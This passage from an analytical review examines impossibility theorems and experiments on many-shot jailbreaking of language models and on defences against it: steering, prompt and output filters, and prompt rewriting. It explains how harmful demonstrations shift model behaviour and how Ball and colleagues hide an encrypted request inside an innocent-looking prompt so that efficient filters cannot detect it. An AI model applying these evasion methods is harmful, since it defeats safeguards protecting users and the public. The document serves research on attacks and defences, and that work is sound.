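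Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B did behave as the evidence account predicts, with harmful examples raising the attack success rate and harmless ones not raising it. After tuning, harmful examples had less effect than before and harmless ones had more. Part of this change may be deliberate, since Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. The result is still awkward for the theory, which is mainly meant for models that have had safety training but describes this model better before that training.

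A simpler explanation is that models get worse at many things, including refusing, as their prompts grow. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark for long prompts, tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Accuracy at tracking changing information and at learning patterns still fell as the input grew, and post-trained models often did worse than their base models. In Wolf's framework, this would mean that P₊ itself behaves worse after a long prompt, without P₋ having to take over. Kim and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind but did not look inside the models to check it.

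Kim and colleagues' experiments have other limits. Most of the prompts also contained an instruction meant to weaken the model's refusals, so most of the results don't isolate the effect of the added text. They measured success rates, which can hide a steady change in the NLL. They also took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones. They suggest that this difference could explain why mixing topics helped in the 2024 study but not in theirs.

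These results do not contradict Theorem 1 because it is an existence theorem. It does not guarantee that every long harmful text will work, and it does not rule out success with harmless text. But Kim's results weaken the case for using the theorem to explain why real long prompts succeed.

### How do current models fare?

These three groups mostly studied open models released in 2024. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) later used many-shot prompts as a baseline against four models, and they succeeded between 12.5% and 50% of the time, depending on the model. Published many-shot results for the current frontier models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are hard to find, though the companies may well run such tests privately.

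OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two other kinds of jailbreak test, one using a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models and one using attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". The phrase may refer to long conversations or long runs as an agent, and the claim does not show how an attack's success changes with the number of examples. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

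Better scores on the fixed prompts are partly expected, because OpenAI built them to defeat earlier models. The adaptive test is harder because the model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. In *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, describes the result as better than before but far from 100%. OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers that add protection in production. Theorem 1 also leaves out such classifiers, so an attack that it guarantees will work on the model could still fail against the whole system.

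Robustness in one area may not carry over to another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, the researcher Xander Davies says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

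## Which other impossibility results build on this work or reach similar conclusions?

Theorem 1 depends on the mixture assumption and covers only the model itself, not the filters that companies put around it. Other researchers have since proved related limits, some with the same kind of mixture, some with other assumptions, and some for the filters. Without an assumption like Wolf et al.'s, none of the results below shows that long prompts must succeed.

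### The same bound for example dialogues

The result closest to Theorem 1 is in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023). They studied the same kind of prompt as the later many-shot study, but with at most 20 examples. They write the model's distribution as a harmful component P_H with weight λ and a safe component P_S with weight 1 − λ, so λ is the same quantity as Wolf's α. This split comes from an earlier paper on in-context learning by three of Wolf's co-authors. Wei, Wang and colleagues cite Wolf et al. only to support the point that training is unlikely to bring λ to exactly zero.

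Their theorem concerns a harmful request that follows k examples of an assistant complying with other harmful requests. Each answer has a harmfulness between 0 and 1. The model's expected harmfulness comes within ε of P_H's own if

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

Here Δ, the minimum evidence that one harmful answer gives for P_H over P_S, plays the role of β. With the values used earlier for Theorem 1, the bound is again just under five.

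Wei and colleagues make stronger assumptions than Wolf et al. Theorem 1 needs each sentence to give enough evidence on average, and guarantees only that some prompt works. Wei and colleagues require every example to give more than Δ, but then any set of examples works if it uses P_H's most likely answers. They also assume that each component answers a request in the same way whatever comes before it. This keeps the harmful component harmful, as Theorem 1 requires, but it also means that later examples carry as much evidence as earlier ones. The bound is therefore as hard to reconcile with the many-shot power law as any other account in which the evidence per example is constant.

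Their own measurements also fit poorly with the assumption that each example adds the same amount of evidence. On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, the small open model Vicuna 7B complied 1% of the time with no examples, 8% with one, 45% with five and 87% with ten. If the success rate is the weight of P_H, the first example multiplied the odds by almost nine, while the sixth to tenth examples together multiplied them by about eight. GPT-4's rate rose more abruptly, from 1% with five examples to 46% with ten. If its odds had kept growing at that pace, the rate would have reached 99% with fifteen examples, but it reached 79%.

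The theorem also has a version for defence, in which examples of refusals bring the model close to P_S. The bound is the same with 1 − λ in place of λ, and since λ is small in a safety-trained model, the term ln 1/(1 − λ) is close to zero. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is why their defence needed only one or two refusals, while the attack needed many more examples. But this bound applies to a prompt that contains refusals and no attack, where the model is already within λ of safe behaviour without any examples. When Wei and colleagues put refusals before ten harmful examples on Vicuna, one refusal cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 59%, and a second cut it only to 56%.

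### Steering the model while it runs

After proving Theorem 1, which concerns attacks, Wolf, Wies and colleagues studied a defence in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024). They kept the behaviour score B but not the mixture. Theorem 1 applies to a model that nobody alters after training. In steering, the developer alters the model's internal representations as it runs by adding a vector that points from bad answers towards good ones.

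Let B₀ be the model's score without steering and r the strength of the steering. If the resulting change in the last layer separates good answers from bad ones by a fixed margin, then

B ≥ tanh(s·r + arctanh B₀)

where s depends on the model and the margin. In terms of odds, steering multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least e^(2sr). Enough steering can therefore bring any score above −1 close to +1.

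Steering also disturbs answers unrelated to the behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that this disturbance is random with respect to right and wrong answers, and derive an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer. The limit falls in proportion to r² when the steering strength r is small, and approaches zero as 1/r² when r is large. Alignment improves in proportion to r when r is small, so weak steering improves alignment more than it lowers the limit.

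In experiments on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the score for every behaviour tested, and the models still answered multiple-choice questions reasonably well. The curves had the predicted shape, but the constants agreed less well. Fitting the formula gave s between 0.5 and 3, while a direct estimate from the last layer gave 0.1 to 0.4.

Wolf and colleagues present this as a guarantee of an aligned response to any adversarial attack, but the strength required depends on the attack. If P₋ never behaves well, the odds of a good answer after n sentences from P₋ are roughly e^(−βn)/α, and the formula guarantees even odds only when the strength r reaches (βn − log 1/α)/(2s). For ten sentences, with β = 5, log 1/α = 20 and s = 1, the required strength is 15. Wolf and colleagues expect the loss of helpfulness to become severe between 1 and 10.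 A developer who fixes the strength in advance therefore has no guarantee against sufficiently long prompts. If P₋ sometimes behaves well, its score stays above −1, and one strength may be enough for prompts of every length.

They also claim that no guarantee of this kind is possible without altering the model at inference time. This claim goes beyond Theorem 1, which does not apply to a model whose training has removed the ill-behaved component.

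### Jailbreaks without a mixture

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) cites Wolf et al. but splits the prompt instead of the model. The "concept" is what the request is about, and the "query" is how it is phrased. The attacker can change the query but not the concept.

Their first theorem is that a model that imitates its pretraining data well will also imitate the harmful part. The error on harmful prompts is at most the overall error divided by the share of harmful prompts in the data. This error is a distance that cannot exceed 1, so if 1% of the prompts are harmful, the theorem is informative only when the overall error is below 0.01.

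The second theorem, which they title "Jailbreak is unavoidable", concerns the model after safety training. For one harmful concept, imagine a list of the n texts that the model might produce, some harmful and some safe. The model's n probabilities define a point in a high-dimensional space. A jailbreak succeeds if the harmful texts together reach some small probability p, and the attacker can move the point a distance ε towards that region. The chance that the attacker can find a jailbreak is then at least

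1 − γ_s·(1 − Φ(a_ε))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a_ε grows with ε, with n and with the share of harmful texts. The chance is over the different models that training might have produced. The factor γ_s measures how densely these models cluster in the region that the attacker cannot push them out of, compared with an even spread over all possible points. If a_ε is 3 and γ_s is 10, the chance is at least 98.7%. If γ_s is above about 740, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

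How much the theorem proves therefore depends on γ_s. Su and colleagues argue that the safe region stays small because people can never write enough safe answers to match the number of possible harmful ones. But safety training aims to concentrate models in that region, and a model can put nearly all its probability on a few refusals however many harmful texts exist.

They also assume that an attacker can move the model's output far enough, which is what Wolf's team set out to prove. Prompt length does not appear in the theorem, though a longer prompt might give the attacker a larger ε. They leave attacks that use in-context learning for future work.

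Their analysis led them to change RLHF. Standard RLHF penalises a model for drifting from the answers it gave before this training, even when the prompt is harmful. On harmful prompts, their version instead penalises drift from the answers the earlier model gives when a safety instruction is added. Averaged over eleven kinds of prompt, the attack success rate fell from 42% to 37% on HarmBench and from 28% to 21% on AdvBench, so most of the successful attacks still worked.

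Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) start from a weaker condition in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They call training "support-preserving" if every answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. This almost immediately implies that a model capable of harmful answers remains capable of them. Ordinary language models meet the condition because they give every string of tokens some probability, unless the sampling method cuts off the unlikely ones.

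The condition is easier to satisfy than the mixture assumption, but it implies much less. Even the model from the earlier example, which ignores its prompt, satisfies the condition, and no prompt can make that model misbehave more often.

### Can filters outside the model stop the attack?

A company can filter prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Many-shot prompts should be fairly easy to catch, since they are long and full of undisguised harmful text. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that efficient filters cannot always work. They do not cite Wolf et al., and their argument comes from cryptography.

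Their main theorem is about prompt filters that run much faster than the model. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. In the version they use, the solver must square a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Whoever set the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices between words. Ball and colleagues replace these random choices with an encrypted harmful request and a puzzle whose solution is the decryption key. The result reads like an innocent prompt, and a filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot tell it from one. They construct a model that recovers the choices from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The prompt has to be long enough to hold the hidden message, but its length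 does not itself make the model more likely to comply.

The result extends to any polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model, if the attacker and the model share a secret key or the model has a public key. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, if a watermark in the text can survive the rewriting.

They show that every model has a counterpart whose harmful outputs no efficient output filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs. The harm depends on a hidden message that the filter cannot decode. They point out that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't rule out catching openly written instructions for a crime.

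These theorems are about models that someone could build, and Ball and colleagues concede that the models behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that cost over $60 million. The warning is reasonable for a company filtering a model it does not trust. But the theorems show only that no efficient filter works for every possible model, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. A particular model may be unable to read hidden messages, and the theorems do not cover filters with access to the model's internals.

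Dutt and colleagues extend this argument to ordinary safety training. They propose that if harmful answers remain possible, any filter limited to q queries per prompt will let some through. The proposition depends on an implicit condition that the filter must return one of the model's answers, because a filter that can refuse could block everything.

Even with that condition, the remaining harm could be tiny. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 24% of the time on every prompt, and the filter detects harm perfectly. The filter fails only when all q samples are harmful, which happens on fewer than one in a billion prompts when q is 16. The more specific lower bounds in the appendix have only proof sketches. One relies on a constructed family of models, as in the work of Ball and colleagues, and the other shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows.

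Dutt and colleagues also report a "harm floor" in experiments. With their simplest filter, the harmful rate of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For Nemotron-3-Super, with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 12% and then to 9%. Nemotron's rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, so it is weak evidence of a floor. The experiments also used keyword rules both to select answers in the filter and to judge which answers were harmful. Dutt and colleagues say their results do not show that alignment is impossible.

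In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study defences that rewrite the prompt before the model reads it. They give every prompt a danger score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold τ. They prove that no such defence can simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and bring every prompt's score strictly below τ. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and that the score varies continuously.

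A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and the threshold τ is 0.5. The defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, which is not strictly below the threshold.

The failure in this example is very small. A defence that lowers every score above 0.5 to exactly 0.5 is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone and never lets a score exceed the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless if behaviour at the threshold is benign. To show that some prompts remain clearly unsafe, they need the further condition that danger rises faster near the threshold than the defence can reduce it.

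They tested this stronger result using 82 points on a map of prompt styles for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The theorem predicted that three would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. But they had designed the defence to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction of improvement, so we can learn little from its failure about better defences. When they used a discontinuous defence that could move prompts further, no point stayed unsafe.

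Real prompts are also strings of separate tokens, not points in a connected space. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove a milder result, that a defence which leaves safe prompts alone and makes all the others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Replacing every harmful prompt with the same harmless one does this, and few users would object. Software has checked their proofs, so any doubt is about how well the assumptions describe real systems.

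They list many-shot jailbreaking as evidence for a prediction that long contexts make defence exponentially harder. The prediction comes from counting the cells in a grid that a defender would have to check one by one, and they accept that a defence that learns general patterns could avoid this. The many-shot study measured how attacks improve with more examples, not how much harder defence becomes.

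Bhatt and colleagues warn against reading their theorems as proof that defence is futile. The theorems do not cover safety training, output filters, human review or classifiers that reject prompts without rewriting them. Of these, the classifiers matter most for many-shot attacks, because a classifier that rejects a long run of harmful examples does not need to rewrite the prompt.

| Result | Link to Wolf et al. | Does prompt length matter? | What would escape it |
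|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Same kind of mixture | Yes, through the number of examples | Components that change their answers with context |
| Wolf and colleagues, on steering | Same team and behaviour score | Longer attacks may need stronger steering | Attacks for which steering fails to separate good answers from bad |
| Su and colleagues | Cite it, but assume something else | Only if it extends the attacker's reach | Models concentrated firmly enough on safe answers |
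| Ball and colleagues | Independent | Only to hold the hidden message | Models that cannot decode such messages, or filters that see inside the model |
| Dutt and colleagues | Independent | No | Training that removes harmful answers, or filters that can refuse |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Independent | Not in the main theorem | Rejecting prompts instead of rewriting them |
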